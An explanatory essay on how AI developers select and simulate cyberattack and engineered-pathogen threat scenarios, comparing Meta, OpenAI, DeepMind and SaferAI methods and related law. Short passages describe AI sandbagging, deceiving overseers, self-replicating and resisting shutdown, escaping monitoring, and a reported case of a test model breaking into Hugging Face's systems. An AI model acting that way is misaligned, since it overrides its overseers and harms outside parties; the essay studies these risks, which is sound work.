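# Cyberattack and engineered-pathogen scenarios in frontier AI threat modelling: how they are chosen and simulated

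## What is a threat scenario, and why do AI developers model these two kinds?

Threat modelling means systematically working out who could cause a harm, how, and what they would need. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, use it to judge whether a new model could help bring about a catastrophe. A threat scenario describes one route to a large-scale harm, including the actor, the target, the sequence of stages and the result. Two kinds of scenario appear in nearly every company's published policy. In one, a model assists with a cyberattack or carries it out alone, causing deaths or enormous financial losses. In the other, a model helps someone obtain a biological weapon.

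These policies date back to September 2023. They have various names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), and most set out which dangers the company looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, surveys twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

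### Where the method comes from

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes threat modelling for AI as adapted from security engineering and national security planning. An engineer protecting a bank's payment system, for example, lists the people who might attack it, the places where they could get in and the damage each attack would do, and then decides what to fix. National security planners reason in much the same way about hostile states and armed groups.

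An AI developer is in a different position from the bank's engineer. Its model is usually not the target but a tool that an attacker might use, and the developer controls almost nothing else in the scenario. It doesn't control the victim's defences, or the attacker's money or access to a laboratory. So it has to compare how far the attacker would get with the model and without it. That takes two estimates, where the engineer needs one, and the estimate without the model can be the harder one to make.

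AI developers also have less evidence to work from than nuclear engineers do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a nuclear engineer can often start from historical failure rates of components, while AI developers rely on expert judgement about models that may not exist yet. An analyst can begin with a terrible event and ask how AI might enable it, or with a model's capabilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, but company policies tend to emphasise one.

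### From outcome to decision at Meta

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes an "outcomes-led" approach, in which the company first names catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent. Its staff, with outside experts where appropriate, then look for causal pathways that could be enough to produce each outcome. These pathways are the threat scenarios. For each scenario, they list the enabling capabilities, which are the things a model must be able to do for the scenario to work. They design tests for those capabilities, and Meta uses the results to help decide whether and how to release the model. Meta argues for starting with outcomes because they are more stable than capabilities. For example, a ruinous attack on a company's network will still be worth preventing in five years, whatever models can do by then.

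The decision turns on three risk levels, which Meta assigns before counting any safeguards:

- At "moderate or lower", the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and Meta can deploy it.
- At "high", deployment could substantially contribute to at least one scenario. Meta then deploys only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to moderate.
- At "critical", merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially, or releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario in a way that no safeguard can fix in the planned deployment context. Development itself then depends on safeguards.

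Meta added the phrase "substantially contribute" after the first version of its framework. That version, which METR quotes, defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The second version keeps "uniquely enable" for only one branch of the critical level. This change seems to make the thresholds stricter, since a model can make an attack far cheaper without being indispensable to it.

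Meta decides domain by domain how much counts as substantial. For its first two cyber outcomes, it begins with simple, self-contained hacking exercises. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model is at the moderate level or lower and can stop testing. A model that does better gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests in realistic networks are complete. A model that fails easy exercises, when the testers have tried properly to get the best out of it, is unlikely to manage a hard campaign, but success on the easy exercises is much weaker evidence that it could. The value of these scores also depends on how well the scenario connects them to the casualties and financial ruin that the modelling started from.

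### One cyber scenario, taken apart

In the first cyber scenario on Meta's list, the target is an organisation with security typical of its kind. The attacker gets into the network, gains wider access, finds valuable data, and finishes with an act such as demanding a ransom or stealing critical intellectual property. The harm is large-scale casualties or a significant financial loss. Meta doesn't specify the attacker in this scenario, although its wider framework covers both states and non-state groups and separates high-skill from low-skill actors. This example assumes a small criminal gang with modest skills.

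The ordered stages of the attack are called the kill chain, and the gang has to complete all of them. The gang's baseline is what it could achieve without the model's help, which might be only the first stage. Uplift is how much the model improves on that baseline, by raising the gang's chance of success or by making the attack faster, larger or cheaper. Meta includes this comparison in its scenario by requiring that the attack take significantly less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. A bottleneck is a stage that currently stops or slows most attackers.

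An invented example shows why analysts focus on bottlenecks. Suppose the attack has five stages, and the gang has a 90% chance of success at four of them and a 5% chance at the other, assuming it reaches each stage. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance of completing the attack. An AI model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises the total to just under 4%, while one that lifts the hard stage from 5% to 50% raises it to about 33%. But if a second stage also stood at 5%, the same help with the first hard stage would leave the total below 2%. Help with one bottleneck therefore adds much less to the overall chance of success when another remains. Accordingly, Meta's harder cyber tests include automating a single step that the company has identified as a current bottleneck through threat modelling.

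The baseline is hard to define because what people can do without the model keeps changing. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR surveyed in December 2025, compares the help a novice gets on biological and chemical threats with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so they count all the help that AI has added since. The alternative is to count only what a new model adds to what is already available, including rival models. The Frontier Model Forum sees a problem with each approach. A fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline permits what it calls "risk creep", where each release adds a little to the last and no single release seems significant.

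### Starting from capabilities instead

Most companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version in METR's survey, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The policy required stronger protections once a model reached that threshold. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

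These companies also start their reasoning from scenarios, although the scenarios don't appear in the rule that triggers action. Google DeepMind sets its levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then determining the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. In an outside assessment of Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, describes the company mapping actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is nearing a threshold.

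The approaches differ in how they treat release. A company can offer a model through a monitored interface or publish its weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download. Whether the model meets a capability threshold doesn't depend on that choice. Meta's rating can, because it applies to a model in a particular deployment context, and people who hold the weights can retrain the model in ways that users of an interface cannot. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. They use a capability threshold to identify models that need closer scrutiny, then a threshold for outcomes or remaining risk to decide whether a model is safe to release with safeguards in place. On that account, Meta differs from the others mainly in emphasis.

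A capability threshold is easier to test than an outcome threshold, and easier for outsiders to check, but a model may cross it without changing what any real attacker can do. An outcome threshold is tied directly to the harm, but applying it takes more judgement about attackers, defences and safeguards. Outsiders can check little of that judgement at Meta, because the company withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios and the full lists of capabilities while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

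### Why cyberattacks and biological weapons recur

Ten of the twelve policies in METR's survey cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Naver's policy mentions biochemical weapons but not cyberattacks, and Cohere's mentions malware but not biological weapons.

The most obvious reason for modelling these two kinds of scenario is their severity. A weapon that spreads disease could kill many people and nobody could recall it, and one cyberattack could disable several essential services at once. The actors are also identifiable, since states, criminals and terrorist groups have all pursued one or the other. An analyst can therefore describe their skills and resources and examine what limits them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers worry particularly about AI giving poorly resourced groups capabilities that only a few well-resourced groups used to have.

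Another reason to model these two kinds of attack is that both break into stages, and a company can test a model on at least some of them. Security professionals already train on isolated practice networks, known as cyber ranges, and a model can attempt the same exercises. In biology, experts can grade a model's answers without anybody making a pathogen. By contrast, Meta's framework also covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system altogether, but the company found that many of the eventual harms may not be foreseeable, so it tests for the failure of particular controls, such as the monitoring of a model in use.

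Ease of testing doesn't show how large a danger is, so the prominence of these two domains is weak evidence that they are the worst ones. They are also not equally testable. Meta's enabling capabilities for cyber are mostly things the model does, such as planning and running an intrusion, while those for biology are mostly knowledge that a person would still have to apply in a laboratory.

### What the commitments and laws require

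Governments and companies have set out the duty to assess these risks in three main texts. Sixteen companies signed the earliest, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counts four more signatories since then. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to assessing risks across a model's life and setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies decide how to assess the risks and where to set the thresholds.

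The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is also voluntary, covers the process in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies can use the code to demonstrate that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof that they do. They may also show compliance by other means. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission's enforcement starts.

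The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to examine four risks, two of which are CBRN weapons and cyber offence. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but doesn't set their number or level of detail. Measure 3.3 requires signatories to build on those scenarios to model the risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, but doesn't specify a method. (The drafters wrote "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.) Measure 3.4 then calls for an estimate of probability and severity, which can be a numerical range or a label such as "moderate".

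The Code is firmer about risk tiers and testers' skill. Measure 4.1 requires companies to define risk tiers for these specified risks in terms of model capabilities, which is closer to the capability-threshold approach than to Meta's. An appendix requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misuse actors in the scenario. A company that chooses an unskilled amateur as the actor therefore sets itself an easier test than one that chooses a skilled team.

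California's Senate Bill 53 is binding law, in effect from 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike Meta's framework, the act defines catastrophe numerically, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. It does not prescribe scenarios or a way of modelling them.

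Its definition covers some scenarios more readily than others. Expert-level assistance from the model is enough for CBRN weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The criminal gang above would probably fall outside the definition, even if the damage passed a billion dollars, because it directs the model at every stage. The act also excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer cannot use that exclusion on the grounds that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

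Leaving the method open has some merit while the method is this immature. In *A call for better risk modelling*, Jan and Charbel argue that the state of the art has severe flaws, but they also see an opening in the Code's wording, because better methods from academics and civil society groups would raise the standard that companies have to meet. The signatories are still working on the method too. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one of the main topics at the third meeting of their taskforce was how companies should forecast when their models will reach higher levels of capability.

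## Which scenarios qualify for modelling?

A company could list far more routes to catastrophe than it could test, so it needs a rule for choosing among them, and Meta and OpenAI have each published one. Meta applies four criteria to decide which outcomes belong in its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five for deciding which capabilities the company tracks most closely. OpenAI credits Meta's first framework, published two months earlier, as an influence. Under both companies' rules, a risk must meet every criterion.

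| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that they could simulate | Staff can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | Staff can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Catastrophic (Meta) or severe (OpenAI) | The harm is large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |
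| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that actor or for that cost, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI | The same, but without frontier AI, and with the tools of 2021 as an example of what already exists |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or no feasible remedy exists | The same |

The lists of criteria differ less than their lengths suggest, because Meta's definition of "plausible" includes testability. An outcome that every expert finds believable still fails Meta's first criterion if nobody can define a scenario to simulate. This is an odd use of the word, since a danger can be likely even if nobody knows how to simulate it. OpenAI treats plausibility and testability separately, which makes it easier to see why it has excluded a risk.

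These are criteria for selecting whole outcomes or areas of capability. The non-profit SaferAI has its own rules for narrowing down the many scenarios within one area.

### Three cases

In one scenario, a model runs most of the intrusion for the criminal gang from the previous section. The path to harm is well understood, and testers can stage it on a practice network. The damage is immediate, and stolen data can't be made secret again. If the victim is important enough, the losses could also be catastrophic.

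"Net new" is the difficult criterion here, because skilled people already break into company networks. The attack qualifies only because both companies judge an outcome "as described", and the description includes the actor, scale and cost. Without Meta's requirement of a large saving in money or time, the scenario would be a crime that people already commit. The requirement makes sense because a cheap attack can happen far more often than an expensive one. But nearly any attack becomes net new at a low enough price, so I expect the criterion to exclude few cyber scenarios written with cost in mind.

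Ransoming one company would rarely cause the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. OpenAI worries instead that a model could automate existing attacks and multiply their number until attackers gain a general advantage over defenders.

The second case is a harm that builds slowly. Suppose hospitals rely more and more on AI systems for diagnosis, doctors lose the ability to catch the systems' mistakes, and over fifteen years thousands of patients die who would otherwise have lived. This harm is severe and new, and researchers could test doctors' skills along the way. It fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion because the deaths accumulate gradually and hospitals could retrain their doctors once the pattern became clear.

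A slow harm can still meet the criterion if it can't be remedied. Meta describes a related possibility in which people come to depend on AI to supervise other AI, lose their own skills, and can't feasibly intervene when something goes wrong. That harm is as gradual as the one in the hospitals, but there might be no remedy by the time anyone looked for one. Meta lists it for further study and leaves it out of the main framework because it lacks mature tests.

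The fourth criterion is mainly about whether people could still repair the damage, and it seems to rest on the assumption that they would. A slow harm leaves time to respond, but someone has to notice it and someone has to be willing to pay for the repair.

One severe danger that the companies can't yet test properly is a model that copies itself onto other computers, resists shutdown and acquires the resources to keep running. OpenAI calls this autonomous replication and adaptation, and it might be impossible to reverse. But OpenAI judged in 2025 that its threat models for this danger were not mature enough for full tracking, so the danger fails the "measurable" criterion. Meta discusses much the same danger as a loss of the ability to contain AI and also leaves it out for now, for lack of adequate evaluations. Of the criteria on Meta's list, the one it fails must be "plausible", although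 Meta never calls the danger implausible.

### What happens to the risks that fail

OpenAI puts some of the risks that fail into what it calls Research Categories. There are five of them:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently on tests than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
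- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Some of the five are there because OpenAI can't yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct damage but could weaken the protections against everything else. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for all five, working on ways to measure them, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

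None of the five has its own capability threshold, and they affect a release mainly through the tracked categories. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, for instance, and testers also find that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI requires an argument that the safeguards would withstand that ability. If a model sandbags, OpenAI either finds a way to test around it or assumes a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. But a model could still become much better at replicating itself without crossing any threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

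OpenAI says it moved nuclear weapons into this group because the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting, and because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. Meta emphasises materials, which it considers a stronger bottleneck than any information a model could supply. Scarce materials suggest that AI adds little danger, but secrecy only means that OpenAI can't tell how much it adds. OpenAI still gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because it expects them to be far more severe.

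Meta's list for further study covers nuclear and radiological weapons, physical autonomy, and loss of control of an AI system through either the erosion of human oversight or the failure of containment. Physical autonomy means AI operating machinery such as drones or a water treatment plant. It looks the closest to qualifying, because Meta has already sketched a sample scenario and a first test that takes little effort to run. If a model can't manage a fairly simple drone flight in a simulator, the company might conclude that it couldn't do so in the real world either.

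Risks sometimes move between lists because someone redefines them. OpenAI used to track a single category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 it split this into three, promoted AI self-improvement to a tracked category with its own tests, and left long-range autonomy and autonomous replication for research. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026 by counting the failure of a control as the outcome. It assumes that serious harm would eventually occur once a system no longer performed as intended. That may well be right, but the assumption takes the place of the last part of the causal path to catastrophe.

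If a risk fails to qualify for other reasons, companies leave it out of their frameworks entirely. Meta uses other safety processes for harms that are gradual or can be partly remedied. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because its harms didn't fit the company's definition of severe, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI excludes persuasion under its own criteria but now covers it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's own criteria do, close to the one in California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI doesn't yet have an established method for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks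 that monitoring after release may do more good than testing before it.

### Dangers that nobody has named

Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, object that requiring a named and measurable threat leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. I think this objection is strong, and it gets stronger as models improve, because a model that knows more than its testers may find ways to cause harm that would never come up at their workshops. The requirement also gives companies a reason to spend less on measurement, since a company with fewer measurable risks has fewer obligations.

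The argument for using named scenarios is that a framework has to support decisions. Meta designed its criteria to be implementable and to let it base decisions about development and release on evidence. With a named scenario, staff can say beforehand which test result would stop a release. Something unforeseen might happen with any model, even a harmless one, so that possibility doesn't help staff tell models apart. A company relying on it would have to either stop every release or decide by instinct which ones to stop.

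Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario and that there may always be "unknown unknowns". It holds periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and draws on incidents and near misses. It also allows a critical rating when a model introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company can't bound. This is the closest thing in either framework to a rule about unknown risks. But Meta attaches it to models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and someone must identify the new risk before the rule can apply.

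The reply justifies using scenarios to decide what to test, but it doesn't show that a model which passes is safe in general. Meta concludes only that a model rated moderate or lower needs no specific safeguards for the scenarios and outcomes listed in the framework.

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

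Yet OpenAI had named a closely related danger more than a year before. In its 2025 framework, the company warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing and monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Long-range autonomy was one of the framework's research categories. So the breach suggests that companies can foresee a danger but misjudge when it will arrive, and it is poor evidence that they fail to imagine dangers.

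Developers could also deal with unnamed dangers by taking precautions once a model reaches a certain level of general ability, whatever the threat. Meta already does a little of this by counting any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations as frontier AI, even if nobody expects it to be dangerous, but it then assesses that model against the same named scenarios.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. A rule like this could catch a model whose particular dangers nobody had listed. But a perplexity score doesn't show whether the danger involves pathogens or cyberattacks, so developers would still need scenarios to choose most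 of their safeguards.

### Net new compared with what?

Under Meta's criteria, an outcome is "net new" if people cannot "currently" bring it about without AI, so what qualifies can change over time. Suppose a model writes a powerful hacking program and someone publishes it. Anyone can then run the program without using a model, so on a literal reading the attack is no longer net new, even though AI made it possible. Meta says it may remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria, so in principle a danger could drop out of the framework because it had already come true. I doubt Meta intends this. OpenAI largely avoids the problem by giving 2021 as an example date for existing tools.

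The spread of other AI models causes a different difficulty, and Meta's framework handles it with three different baselines. The baseline for the "net new" criterion is a world without general-purpose AI. The first cyber scenario compares the attack with what is feasible without frontier AI, so its baseline can include older or weaker models. Meta may also test a model's contribution with an uplift study, which it defines as an experiment where the control group can have existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet.

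These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model. An outcome might qualify because it would be impossible without AI, while an uplift study finds that the new model adds almost nothing because the control group already has a rival model that is nearly as good. The framework then covers the risk, but no single model seems to contribute to it. Both findings could be correct, since the criterion covers AI as a whole and the study tests only one model. They become misleading only if someone uses the study to judge whether the outcome meets the criterion. Meta would need to choose which comparison to use before quantifying the baseline.

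When developers measure themselves against their rivals, the burden also falls on the leading company, because every company behind it can argue that the capability is already available. Meta's first framework had a version of this problem. It covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it excluded a model that merely matched the best rival. Meta fixed much of the problem in 2026 by also covering any model likely to equal a model it has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe if left without safeguards.

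Rivals' releases can affect OpenAI's safeguards, but not its choice of risks. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stricter.

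If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no protections, strict safeguards on a second one will inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. This argument for relaxing safeguards holds only if the two models are close substitutes. An attacker who fails with one may succeed with another that has different weaknesses, so a second poorly protected model can still add to the danger. A promise to stay stricter than the other developer also allows a company to weaken its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If several companies adopted the same rule, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards, a form of risk creep. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and it depends on the company's own judgement.

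### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the document, which mostly dates from 2023. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

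No replacement seems to have been published by the end of November 2026, so the five criteria from April 2025 are still the latest version. It's unclear whether OpenAI means to change them. The complaint about the document's age doesn't really apply to them, because OpenAI lists them among its 2025 additions. The reasons reported in August also concern what to do when a model reaches a threshold, rather than which risks should have one.

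The delay does matter for another commitment, because in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. The company has continued to describe its protections in other documents, including *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), which arranges them by stage, from sandboxed research through internal use to public release.

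## How are cyberattack scenarios selected and built?

Google DeepMind and the non-profit SaferAI have both published methods for choosing which cyberattacks to model. DeepMind started from records of how attackers had tried to use AI. SaferAI listed the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then removed most of them.

### From attack records to test challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's method. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. Many of their examples are mundane, such as researching published software flaws, polishing a fraudulent email or getting help with a script. Records like these show what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether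 it helped them or how much damage followed. For some of this missing information, the researchers used a public database of major cyber incidents and detailed accounts of breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

They then looked for types of attack that were common, could do serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This gave them seven archetypes:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access
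- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which gets at the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make it cheap to do work that used to take skilled people months. To find where AI would cut attackers' costs most, they propose tracking those costs across a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

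They compared costs within an attack using the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage sequence from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or tool (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses it to exploit a weakness (exploitation). The attacker then secures lasting access (installation), controls the target remotely (command and control) and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing or destroying data (actions on objectives).

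Mandiant's data supplied a first list of bottlenecks. Ten offensive-security experts at Google then checked it against thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. Each expert worked on two attacks, and a colleague either estimated the same attack separately or commented on the first estimate. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

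Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and took about 19%. Actions on objectives came third at nearly 18%, but that figure falls to 11% without SolarWinds. With so few cases, and only one or two experts estimating each, the ranking below the top two stages could easily change.

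This definition of a bottleneck is also narrower than "a stage that stops most attackers". A Google expert may take two days to finish a stage that an amateur would never complete, and such a stage wouldn't show up in the survey. The results are therefore a better guide to how AI might speed up skilled attackers than to how it might help beginners.

Finally, the team obtained 50 challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system, evading detection or working its way through a simulated network. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including half of the eight easy challenges but only one of the twelve hard ones. The researchers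 judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That judgement is now outdated, since OpenAI designated Astra as Critical the following year.

The differences between skills have held up better than the overall score. The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges that involved staying hidden and 30% of those on developing malware, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Most evaluations at the time concentrated on exploitation, the skill where this model was weakest. Each percentage is based on a handful of challenges, but the results support DeepMind's decision to work from the whole attack chain.

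The last step in the method is weaker. DeepMind set out to measure how much time and money a model would save an attacker, but it mostly reported how many challenges the model solved. Estimating the savings from those results still takes judgement.

### Combining attackers, targets and methods

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe an attack by its actor, target and vector (the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm). They considered adding the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences, but decided that actor, target and vector mostly determine both.

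SaferAI classifies actors using a scale of "operational capacity" published by Nevo and colleagues in 2024. The scale runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states. It classifies operations rather than people, since a state's hackers can also run a simple scam. SaferAI therefore defines an OC3 actor as one who can mount operations up to OC3 and no higher.

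The researchers drew their targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, which they sorted into four groups. The first contains organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals. The second contains targets of interest to foreign states, such as defence contractors. The third contains infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, such as power and water, and the fourth contains transport and emergency services.

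For vectors, they began with DeepMind's seven archetypes but found them incomplete. Phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack and could lead to fraud, ransomware or espionage. They worked with four cybersecurity experts to describe fuller attack sequences.

Five levels of actor, four groups of targets and seven vectors would make 140 combinations. Murray and colleagues used four rules to narrow the list to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic ones because hobbyists, for example, generally can't attack critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and they removed near-duplicates.

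| | Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceiving staff, including through fraudulent business email |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | The same | Buying login details, then stealing data and demanding payment |
| 3 | Initial access broker | OC2 | The same | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | The same | Overwhelming a service with traffic from many machines |
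| 5 | Ransomware, small company | OC3 | A small company of the same kind | Entering through an internet-facing application, then both locking and stealing data |
| 6 | Ransomware, large company | OC3 | A large company of the same kind | The same as scenario 5 |
| 7 | Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | A small infrastructure site | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then disrupting them |
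| 8 | Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | A large infrastructure site | The same as scenario 7 |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Stealing data with malware that keeps changing its form |

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same actor and method and differ only in the size of the target. The same is true of scenarios 7 and 8. Larger organisations tend to be better defended, so the researchers can use each pair to examine whether AI helps attackers move up to victims that used to be too hard for them. A single scenario couldn't answer this, because a rise in attacks on large companies might only mean that AI was helping attackers hit everyone more often.

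SaferAI's nine scenarios cover targets unevenly, with six involving organisations with money or data and none involving transport or the emergency services. For simplicity, SaferAI also measures all harm in dollars, so an attack that shut down a hospital would be measured by its cost. This works better for comparing crimes than for applying Meta's or OpenAI's frameworks, which also count deaths.

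### Dividing an attack into stages

After choosing a scenario, SaferAI divided it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. ATT&CK groups this behaviour into 14 tactics, or aims: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Lockheed Martin's seven stages overlap with much of this list, but SaferAI preferred the longer list because it can describe both a simple scam and a state's months-long operation.

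Few attacks need all 14 tactics, or use them in that order. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. Their phishing scenario, for instance, leaves out lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) because the fraudster doesn't need it.

SaferAI makes some exceptions when multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps, to avoid counting an obstacle twice. Suppose experts estimate a 50% chance that a malicious program will run, having already allowed for antivirus software. Multiplying by a separate probability of evading antivirus software would make the attack look harder than it is. An attacker who fails at a preparatory stage never starts the attack, so SaferAI sometimes treats these stages as certain to succeed and accounts for failures by lowering the number of attempts.

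The researchers divide some tactics further into techniques, the particular methods an attacker might use, when AI might help with one method more than another. They don't do this when a stage almost always succeeds or when nobody knows how the attacker would proceed. They then have to decide how the methods combine. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working, an attacker who needs both has a 25% chance of getting through the stage. The chance is 75% if either method is enough and there is time to try both, and 50% if there is time for only one.

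The more traditional tool is an attack tree, which maps the different series of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal, including alternative routes that a plain list of tactics leaves out. SaferAI rejected it for three reasons. A detailed tree has to describe a particular network, and no single network can represent every small company, since AI may help more against some than others. Data on how often each step succeeds is scarce at that level of detail. Experts would also have to estimate so many connected probabilities that the task might be impossible, and the result might fit their guesses too closely. Even the simpler version of the small-company ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

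In the simpler version, every tactic either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as a complete success, even though those traces may lead to discovery later. Attackers may also use a tactic several times, and the expert has to give one figure that covers all the attempts. These limitations seem acceptable for comparing broad types of attack, but a company that wanted to know whether its own network was safe would need the tree.

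### Where company thresholds agree
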